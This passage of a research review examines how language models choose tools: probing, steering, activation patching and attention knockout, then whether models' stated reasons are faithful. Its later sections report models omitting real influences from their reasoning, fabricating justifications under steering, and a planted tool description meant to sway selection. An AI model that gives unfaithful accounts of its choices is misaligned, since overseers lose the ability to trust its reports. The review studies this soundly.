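| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 95% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 3% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10% | 82% |
| Text encoder, request only | | 81% |

The encoder did about as well as the best hidden states and better than most. The topic of a request, such as the weather, is usually enough to tell which tool the benchmark expects. A researcher who reads "weather tool" from a hidden state may therefore have found only the topic of the request. Even on MetaTool, a benchmark where the model chooses among ten similar tools, the encoder reached 75%, compared with 43% to 77% for the hidden states of three instruction-tuned models.

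A model can also fail to use information that is present in its hidden states. Researchers could identify the tool from the base models' hidden states in most cases, yet the models hardly ever wrote the correct call. Wrong formatting doesn't fully explain this, because two Gemma base models did no better when the researchers supplied the opening of the answer.

Another test shows that the state contains more than the topic. Wu and colleagues kept a request the same, deleted the tool it called for, and recorded which other tool the model named instead. This gave 35 substitutions across three models. The last-layer state identified the substitute in 22 of them when the model was given the shortened list, and in 7 when it was given the full list. Since the request didn't change, the tool list must have affected the state. But deleting a tool removes its name and arguments as well as its description,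 so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the description.

### Steering from one tool to another

To steer a model from tool a to tool b, Wu and colleagues add a multiple of the difference between the two tool vectors to the decision token's hidden state h:

h ← h + α(v_b − v_a)

They usually set α to 0.7. They make the change once, before the model writes anything, and the model generates the rest of the call normally.

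The main experiment used 15 invented tools, which form 210 ordered pairs. For each tool, two requests were used to build the vector and a third to test it. Across eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering in the last layer made the model write the target tool's full name in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs. Random vectors of the same length, tested on three of the models, switched the tool choice in no more than three of the 210 pairs.

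The 210 pairs provide less evidence than 210 independent pairs would, because each request and each target tool appears in 14 of them. When the researchers resampled the tools as well as the requests, the 95% intervals widened to about 20 points on either side of each estimate.

Many of the failures occur because four of the tools have names that start with `get`. An edit in the last layer at the decision token can change only the first token the model writes, because the model still attends to the unedited prompt when it writes later tokens. Steering a weather request towards `get_news` raises the score of `get`, which the model was already going to write, and the model then completes the name as `get_weather`. Steering a request for one of the other 11 tools can reach at most one of these four. That leaves at most 165 pairs that steering could switch, and it switched 72% to 99% of them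 across the eight models. When the tools were renamed so that each name started with a different token, steering switched 79% to 90% of all pairs in three models.

Steering also did badly on near-synonyms. It never switched a call from `send_email` to `send_message`, and it failed for all ten tools in a set of similar sports tools. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the vectors for such tools are nearly parallel, so their difference contains little to steer with. The shared first word probably matters too, since steering switched the call in 19 of 36 trials on three pairs of near-synonyms with different first words, such as `get_weather` and `fetch_weather`. On MetaTool's similar tools, steering switched 64% to 68% of calls, and it worked less often the more alike the two tool vectors were.

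Steering can produce a call unrelated to the request. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 4B from the alarm tool to the stock-price tool on the request "Set alarm for 7am.", the model wrote a call for the price of Apple shares. The intervention shows that a direction in the hidden state can control the tool's name, but not that the model normally chooses a tool by moving in that direction.

### More than a push on the tool's name

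Steering might work simply by making the target tool's name more likely. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final hidden state by that token's output weights. Anyone who knows those weights can raise a name's score directly, without learning anything about how the model chooses tools.

Wu and colleagues therefore built an "output direction" from the output weights of the two tools' first tokens and compared it with the steering direction at equal strength. They also tested the steering direction after removing its component along the output direction. The table shows for how many of the 210 pairs the model's choice switched on the renamed list. The steering direction had its largest advantage at the middle layer.

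| Model and layer | Steering direction | Steering direction without the output part | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 108 | 101 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 187 | 1 | 210 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 123 | 103 | 69 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 188 | 2 | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 63 | 60 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 165 | 1 | 210 |

In the last layer, steering only raises the score of the tool's name. Raising that score directly works every time, and steering almost never works without the part that raises it. In the middle layers, the steering direction keeps nearly all its effect without that part, so it must change something that later layers turn into a name. The researchers chose the middle layers using the same requests that appear in the table, which favours the steering direction, but it also did better on held-out requests with the same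 layers.

The main result, that steering switches 56% to 78% of calls, comes from the last layer, where the explanation is least interesting. Steering switches fewer calls in the middle layers, but those layers provide the evidence that tool vectors capture part of the choice.

### Patching between two requests

Steering uses a vector that the researcher built. Patching uses states that the model produced itself, and so comes closer to what happens in an ordinary run. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt and a destination prompt, copies a state from the source run into the destination run, and lets the model continue. If m is the score of one tool's name minus the score of the other's,

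recovery = (m_patched − m_destination) / (m_source − m_destination)

Recovery is 0 when the patch has no effect and 1 when it fully reproduces the source's preference.

Wu and colleagues patched the decision token's whole hidden state between pairs of requests that needed different tools. On Gemma 3 4B, recovery was about zero at layer 13, 0.76 at layer 20 and 1.00 at the last layer. The 1.00 is guaranteed because the output at that point depends only on the patched state. The rise between layers 13 and 20 is the main finding because it shows where the difference between the two requests reaches the decision token in a form that affects the tool's name.

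They also patched only the part of the difference that lay along the steering direction. In the 29 layers across five models where the full patch had a clear effect, this part produced 30% to 84% of that effect. The model's own choice therefore depends partly on the steering direction, but also on the rest of the difference.

To find which components write this information, Wu and colleagues patched the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer at a time. (A feed-forward layer transforms each token's vector separately.) In Gemma 3 4B, two heads in layer 17 had the largest effects, and the strongest head had three times the effect of the strongest feed-forward layer. In Qwen 3 4B, the strongest head and the strongest feed-forward layer had about equal effects. The researchers say these components carry the preference but don't fully explain how the model chooses.

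In all these comparisons, the two prompts contained the same tool list but different requests. Patching reveals only what differs between two runs, so it misses whatever the tool text contributes to both. A description could therefore be essential to the choice and not show up in the results.

### Tool lists without descriptions

The main prompts listed each tool as a name followed by its parameters, with no description. The steering and patching results therefore concern models that choose tools by name and parameter list.

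In an appendix, Wu and colleagues repeated the steering on 30 pairs after adding short descriptions, such as "Check current weather conditions" for a weather tool. Of the eight larger instruction-tuned models, five had the same success rate as before, Gemma 3 4B fell from 97% to 90%, Qwen 3 4B rose from 93% to 97%, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 77% to 90%. These are changes of one to four pairs. Steering therefore still works when descriptions are present, but the test doesn't measure whether the descriptions affected the unsteered choice. The researchers leave open what descriptions do to the underlying circuit.

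Three other controls in the appendices bear on the question more directly.

**Names.** The researchers replaced the 15 tool names with `tool_00` to `tool_14` and kept the descriptions and parameter lists. Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B still called the correct tool every time, while Gemma 3 4B fell from 100% to 80%. In most cases, then, the descriptions and parameters together were enough for the models to choose correctly. Repeating the test without the descriptions would show how often the parameters alone are enough. In multi-step airline tasks, the researchers also gave the tools two different sets of meaningless labels. A classifier trained on hidden states under one set predicted the tool just as well under the other, so these states contain information about the tool beyond its label.

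On Gemma 3 4B, the researchers used tool vectors built from English requests to read the tool from the decision token's hidden state when requests were in other languages. Adding English descriptions to the tool list raised reading accuracy from 60% to 93% for Korean and from 67% to 100% for Japanese, a gain of five requests out of 15 in each language. This is the study's clearest sign that descriptions change the hidden state in a useful way, but it doesn't show that the model's tool calls improved too.

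**Order and list contents.** Reordering the list changed the tool vectors much less than changing the tool did. Tool identity accounted for 15% to 18% of the variance in the hidden states, and list position accounted for under 4%. Vectors built with one list still worked about as well as newly built ones after the researchers added or removed five tools. A tool vector appears to depend more on which tool the request needs than on the details of the list, so it is poorly suited to detecting the effect of one description.

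### Following one word through the model

Tracing the effect of a piece of text requires two prompts that differ only in that text. Gong and colleagues traced the effect of the request's verb using the pairs described earlier, in which "write" leads Qwen3-8B to call a tool and "discuss" leads it to answer in text. They ran the "write" prompt and saved its hidden states. Then they ran the "discuss" prompt, replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with the saved one, and checked whether the model began a tool call.

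The patch worked at the verb in the early layers, but in later layers it worked instead at the decision token, where the model makes its prediction. By layer 24 of 36, patching the decision token alone produced a call in all 200 held-out pairs.

A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of request apart from the decision token's state as early as layer 1. But the difference that controls the call stayed close to zero through the first 15 layers and grew sharply only in layers 20 to 23. Reading alone would therefore have detected the information many layers before it affected the call.

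The researchers then averaged the difference between the two kinds of prompt's hidden states at layer 24 over 300 training pairs. Adding this "tool-call vector" to the "discuss" prompts raised the call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts lowered it from 100% to 0%. In long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, adding the same vector turned 70% of text replies into calls, and subtracting it stopped 37% of calls. Random vectors of the same length changed no more than 1.5%. Similar vectors worked in six other models, with varying strength.

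The vector controls whether the model calls a tool, so it doesn't explain which tool the model calls. The verb's effect also depends on which tool is available. When the only tool was `write_file`, "Write" led to a call in 100% of requests and "Review" in 4%. When the only tool was `submit_review`, the rates were 34% and 100%. Gong and colleagues changed the whole tool and measured only call rates. Still, their prompts hold the request fixed and vary the tool text, which is close to what a researcher would need to trace a description's effect.

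Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, traced comments and function names, which work more like descriptions because they tell a reader what code does. They wrote 45 short Python programs, each with one version in which the comment or name contradicted the code and one in which the code contradicted the comment or name. For example, a function might be labeled as a test for odd numbers while its code tested for even ones. Four open-weight models predicted the programs' output, and the contradictions lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points on average.

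Every edit kept the number of tokens the same, so that each later token had a counterpart in the other prompt. The effect of patching peaked around layer 2 for the changed text, around layers 10 and 11 for a few tokens between the changed text and the last token, and around layers 23 to 26 for the last token. In one example, the effect moved from the changed word "odd" to a `0` in the code that tests for evenness, and then to the last token.

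High recovery is almost automatic at both ends, because patching a changed word in an early layer is nearly the same as changing the word, and patching the last token in a late layer is nearly the same as copying the answer. The tokens in between are more informative. The researchers counted only those with a recovery of at least 0.3, and half the runs had at most one. Typical recovery for the counted tokens was 0.52, a figure raised by the 0.3 cutoff.

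### An experiment that traces a description

The same method could trace how a tool description affects the tool call. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues did this, because both patched between prompts that had different requests but the same tool text.

In an invented example, a user asks, "Is it raining in Oslo right now?" The prompt lists two tools, `alpha` and `beta`, with the same parameters. The description of `beta` is always "Gets weather data for a city". The description of `alpha` is "Gets the current weather in a city" in one prompt and "Gets the average weather in a city" in the other. The tools' names start with different tokens and don't indicate what the tools do. The two prompts differ by only one word, and if "current" and "average" take up the same number of tokens, every later token has the same position in both prompts.

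The researcher first checks that the edit changes the model's choice, since otherwise there is no change to trace. Suppose the score of `alpha` minus the score of `beta` is 3.0 with "current" and −1.0 with "average". The matched-pair experiments described earlier are a good source of edits with effects this large.

Next, the researcher patches states from the "current" prompt into the "average" prompt, one layer and one group of tokens at a time. Useful groups are the changed word, the rest of the description, the parameters, the text of later tools, the request and the decision token. If patching the decision token at some layer raises the difference from −1.0 to 2.2, the recovery is (2.2 + 1.0)/(3.0 + 1.0), or 0.8. With six groups and 36 layers, this takes 216 runs per pair of prompts.

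The results would show at which layer the description's effect moves to other tokens, and which tokens those are. High recovery at the request's tokens in the middle layers would suggest that the model matches the description to the request there. If recovery is high only at the decision token, the model may instead be retrieving information from the description only when it chooses a tool.

Patching shows where the difference is, but a high recovery at two places doesn't prove that information travelled from one to the other. To test the route, the researcher can block attention between particular tokens, a technique called attention knockout. Models already contain the necessary mechanism. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain, a mask stops each token from attending to later ones. The weight that token q gives to token k is

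A(q, k) = exp(s_qk + M_qk) / Σⱼ exp(s_qj + M_qj)

where s is the raw attention score and M is the mask, which is 0 for allowed pairs and −∞ for forbidden ones. Setting M to −∞ for the description's tokens makes their weight exactly zero. Chen's experiments changed the same raw scores, but mostly to add attention to whole definitions.

In the invented example, the researcher might find the following with the "current" description in the prompt:

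| Tokens that can't attend to `alpha`'s description | Probability of calling `alpha` |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| The decision token | 0.86 |
| The request's tokens | 0.45 |
| Every later token | 0.30 |

The full block in the last row covers every layer and gives the whole description's effect, 0.60. Blocking the request's tokens removes 0.45 of it, while blocking the decision token removes only 0.04, so most of the influence passes through the request. Repeating the blocks over a few layers at a time would show at which layers information from the description enters.

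If the model reasons before it calls a tool, the researcher should also patch and block the reasoning tokens. When Abdelsalam and colleagues had their models write tests for the code, part of the contradiction's effect appeared at tokens the models had written.

### How a trace can mislead

The choice of contrast limits which effects a trace can detect. Replacing "current" with "average" traces the effect of that one word, but not of "weather in a city", which appears in both prompts. Replacing the description with one about an unrelated subject would trace more of it, but the new description might contradict the tool's parameters.

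Patching also can't locate anything if the two requests differ too much. On Qwen 3 4B, Wu and colleagues got a recovery of 0.99 by patching the first layer's attention output at every token that differed between the requests. They point out that this nearly replaces one request with the other, so the score is weak evidence about the first layer's role.

Results also depend on the measure of success. When Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B on a list of 15 real tools, all 30 steered calls started with the right first token, but only 37% had the right full name, because tools in the same domain shared their first token. Recovery is unreliable when the two prompts lead to nearly the same scores, because the denominator is then close to zero and a tiny change looks like a large recovery. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore checked their results without the pairs whose scores differed by less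 than 0.1, and Wu and colleagues excluded pairs that differed by less than 1.

Models often have several ways to reach the same output, and some components may compensate when a researcher disables others. The same layers can therefore seem decisive when patched in one direction and almost irrelevant when patched in the other. Gong and colleagues exchanged the feed-forward outputs of layers 20 to 23, where the tool-call vector forms, between "write" and "discuss" prompts. Copying the "write" outputs into the "discuss" prompts raised the call rate from 3% to 95%, but copying the "discuss" outputs into the "write" prompts lowered it only from 100% to 93%. The exchange had removed about three quarters of the difference along the tool-call vector, so either the remaining quarter was enough to keep the call rate high or something else compensated.

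Restoring an effect by patching a few components doesn't show that those components are special. An automated search by Gong and colleagues found 18 components in Qwen3-8B. Copying their outputs from the "write" run restored the full difference in scores, but random sets of the same size restored 98% of it on average. Replacing the 18 components in the "write" run removed 60% of the difference, which is better evidence that they matter. A researcher tracing a tool description's effect should patch in both directions and compare the results with random sets of components.

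Patches and added vectors can also put the model into states that no real prompt would produce, and the model may react to the disturbance itself. In one of Gong and colleagues' controls, adding a random vector to layer 24 made Qwen3-8B call a tool on 19% of the "discuss" prompts. In another, a random vector 1.5 times the length of the tool-call vector stopped 74% of Qwen3.5-9B's calls. Without such controls, researchers would have attributed the whole effect to the chosen direction.

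Attention knockout carries the same risk, because each head redistributes the blocked attention among the remaining tokens. To get a baseline for this disturbance, the researcher can block an irrelevant tool's description of the same length. The researcher can also compare a full block with blanking the description in the prompt. Both remove the same text, so if they change the call rate by very different amounts, at least one of the results includes a side effect.

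## The model's own stated reasons

Studying hidden states requires an open-weight model, but a developer can ask any model why it made a call. The model might answer, "I chose `get_current_weather` because its description says it gets the current weather." Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. This answer would be plausible after almost any weather call, but it may not be faithful. The description is in the model's context, so the model could generate the same sentence even if it chose the tool for its name or its position in the list.

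### Before the call and after it

A model's stated reason for choosing a tool can influence the call if the model writes it while reasoning beforehand, but not if a developer asks for it afterwards. A reason written beforehand can influence the call even if it is wrong about the description's role.

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) includes a prompt for generating training data in which a language model receives a request, a tool list and the tools already selected, and must explain why those tools are the best choices and why the others were not chosen. A model trained to write such explanations before its tool calls may refer fluently to tool descriptions whether or not they affect its choices.

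Reasoning before a call can still be useful. *AutoTool* (2025) found that models performed better when trained with written reasons for selecting tools, and that the reasons increased successful tool executions by 13.5%. *PRIOR* (2026) reports better results on five benchmarks from choosing training examples by the average length of reasoning per call rather than by total length. However, *ToolSearcher* (2026) found that turning on the built-in reasoning modes of three general-purpose models did not improve tool selection overall. All three results concern performance, and a model could choose better tools after writing reasons that misstate what influenced its choice.

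Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for signs that models decide before they reason. They trained a simple classifier to predict from hidden states whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two small reasoning models, would call a tool. The classifier's AUROC was already above 0.90 just before the first reasoning token, for both models on two benchmarks.

They then steered the models towards calling a tool. On one benchmark, Qwen3-4B at the highest steering strength called a tool in 62% of the cases where it normally wouldn't have. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was `set_volume`. Without steering, the model reasoned that it couldn't play music. Steering caused it to call the tool, and it justified the call by reasoning that the user might want the song, that only `set_volume` was available, and that it should therefore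 set the volume to 100.

The example shows that written reasoning can justify a choice that has another cause, but it doesn't show that reasoning usually has no effect on the choice. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept steering while the model reasoned, so the steering may have affected the choice partly through the reasoning. Steering worked better with reasoning on (62%) than off (29%). Some of the benchmark's prompts offer no tools, which makes the outcome easy to predict and the classifier's success less surprising. The experiment also tested whether the model calls a tool, not which one it picks.

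A more direct test is to edit the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) lists several published ways to do this, such as cutting the reasoning short, paraphrasing it or inserting a mistake. In the weather example, the researcher could replace the tool name in the model's sentence with the name of a rival tool and let the model continue. If the model now calls the rival tool, the sentence affected the call. To test whether the description led the model to write the original sentence, the researcher would need a fresh run with an edited description.

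### The mention test

The standard test of an explanation has three steps: changing one factor, seeing whether the choice changes, and checking whether the explanation mentions the factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) calls the second step "influence" and the third "mention".

The unit converter that Anand and Chattaraj planted is a good case to try it on. Suppose a model calls `advanced_convert_units`, and the researcher asks it why. The researcher then removes the claim of research-grade accuracy from the tool's description, keeps everything else the same and runs the request again. There are four possible outcomes:

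| | Explanation cites the claim | Explanation doesn't cite the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the claim changes the call | The model disclosed a real influence | The model left out a real influence |
| Removing the claim doesn't change the call | The model gave a reason that the call didn't need | The model was right to leave it out |

The bottom-left outcome doesn't prove that the stated reason is false, because the word "advanced" in the tool's name may make the claim redundant. The researcher can check by removing both the word and the claim.

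A model can also mention a factor without citing it as a reason. If a model writes "I ignored the claim about accuracy", a program that only searches for the words would wrongly count the claim as a reason for its choice. Such a program can also miss paraphrases, a limitation that Cheah and colleagues acknowledge in their own test.

Some tests use only the top row. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a finding by Yanda Chen and colleagues that models' reasoning mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases. This measure catches omissions, but a model that cited every sentence in every description would get a perfect score. Cheah and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the correlation between influence and mention over all four outcomes. If a and b are the counts in the top row of the table and c and d are those in the bottom row, the correlation is

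φ = (ad − bc) / √( (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) )

In an invented example, a researcher removes the accuracy claim in 100 requests, and the model's call changes in 20 of them. The model had cited the claim in 18 of those 20 requests, or 90%, but it also cited the claim in 60 of the 80 requests where removing it changed nothing. The correlation between citing the claim and being affected by it is therefore only 0.14, and the claim affected the call in just 23% of the requests where the model cited it.

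Both the call and the explanation can vary between identical runs, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive. It also notes that asking for an explanation can lower a model's performance. Researchers should record the call before requesting the explanation, because a prompt that asks for both at once may change the call.

### Supplying what a rejected option lacks

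A model's stated reason can also be a flaw in a tool it didn't choose, as in "I didn't use `beta` because its description doesn't mention current conditions." Researchers can test this kind of reason by adding the missing information to the description and asking again.

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran this test on questions about films and people, without tools. Small open-weight models chose among four or six candidates with short profiles, then named a candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. Rastogi then added to that profile either a sentence with the missing fact or, as a control, an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

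In the test with three models and four candidates, the model switched to the rejected candidate on 25 items when the missing fact was added but not when the irrelevant sentence was added. The reverse happened on 7 items. The stated reasons therefore seem somewhat connected to the choice, but the difference of 18 is less than 5% of the roughly 380 items. In the versions with six candidates or three other models, the effect was smaller and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

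The clearest result came from an edit unrelated to the stated reason. In the six-candidate version, Rastogi added the same irrelevant sentence to the profile of either the rejected candidate or a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. On 36 items the model switched to the edited candidate only when that was the rejected one, and on 9 only when it was the unmentioned one. The rejected candidate was usually a closer competitor, so any edit to its profile may have been enough to change the choice. A test on tools would need the same control, especially since a longer description can by itself make a model more likely to call a tool.

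Many of the reasons were also wrong. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile. Asking for a reason also evidently elicits some that the models would not otherwise have given. They named a rival's defect in 72.5% of cases when asked for one and 20.8% when not asked, with almost no change in accuracy.

### Influences the reasoning leaves out

Gema and colleagues tested whether an influence on a model's answer appears in its reasoning, and whether this depends on the source of the influence. They gave 15 open-weight models questions with a cue about the user's preferences, such as a political leaning. The wording was identical whether the cue appeared in the user's message or in a tool's result. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. A language model judged whether each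 answer followed the preference and whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to it.

When answers followed the preference, all 15 models stated this decision less often for cues in tool results than for cues in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference.

Coincidence may account for part of the gap. Each question came with cues for both sides, so a model that always took the same side regardless of the cue would still match it half the time. Answers matched the cue in 58% of cases when it was a plain summary in the user's message, but in only 43% when it was raw material in a tool result. The cue probably didn't influence some of the matching answers, and in those cases it was correct for the reasoning to leave it out. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping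 only questions on which the model took no firm position without a cue.

The researchers told the models to name the source of each piece of information and state how it shaped the answer, but this didn't reliably help. They compared how often models followed a cue from each of the two sources without saying so. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models acknowledged cues in the user's message less often.

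The researchers wrote the tool call in these transcripts themselves, so the experiment measures how models report using a tool's output, not how they report choosing a tool. Tool descriptions normally reach the model in a third place, the tool definitions, which the experiment didn't vary. The experiment still gives a reason to check whether models that readily credit the user's request fail to mention a description's influence.

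### Training models to disclose influences

Cheah and colleagues tried to train models directly to explain their answers faithfully, again without tools. They inserted either a neutral word or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into questions for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models answered, then explained their answers in response to a separate prompt. The researchers rewarded an explanation for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't.

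The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen on hints. On neutral words, it rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The insertion changed the answer in half of the examples. If a model also mentioned the insertion half the time, a correlation of 0.66 would mean its explanations were right in 83% of cases.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned to do this well but still left the influence out of their explanations, which suggests that detecting an influence and disclosing it are different skills.

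The gains carried over to new sets of questions but much less to new kinds of influence. Llama trained on neutral words scored only 0.18 on hints, so a model would probably need training on edited tool descriptions to explain its tool calls better. The researchers labeled which insertions mattered before training began and didn't update the labels as the model changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions shifting to match the old labels.

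### What stated reasons are good for

The best evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from testing whether they help predict behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgments about things like heart disease and income, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted, with and without seeing a model's explanation, how that model would answer when one or two details of the case changed.

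The explanations corrected between 11% and 37% of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack. But the advantage was small, since explanations from other models provided 88% to 95% of the benefit.

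Explanations sometimes made predictions worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

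The same test would work for tools. The predictors would see a request, the tool list and the model's call, then predict the call after an edit to one description. If seeing the model's explanation raised their accuracy from 70% to 76%, it would have reduced their errors by a fifth.

The reasoning a model writes before a call may be more informative when the task is hard. Gema and colleagues describe an argument that a model can do only a limited number of sequential steps internally, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the written text. An agent that must work out a date from several emails, and then check which weather tool forecasts that far ahead, may need to write down the intermediate results. Choosing between two nearly identical weather tools requires no such chain, so the model can do it without writing anything about the choice.

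A model may not explain why it chose a particular tool. Blankenstein and colleagues had models reason briefly before choosing among five equivalent tools. In a preliminary look, they found that the models often didn't justify picking one tool over the others, but they left a systematic analysis for future work. A manipulated model may also invent a justification, which is why AttriGuard relies on replay.

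For a developer, a stated reason is mainly useful for quickly choosing what to test. If the model quotes one sentence of a description in its explanation, testing that sentence takes only two passes through the model, instead of scoring every sentence in the tool list. Since explanations often leave out real influences, the developer should also test a few sentences the model didn't mention, along with the tool's name and its position in the list.
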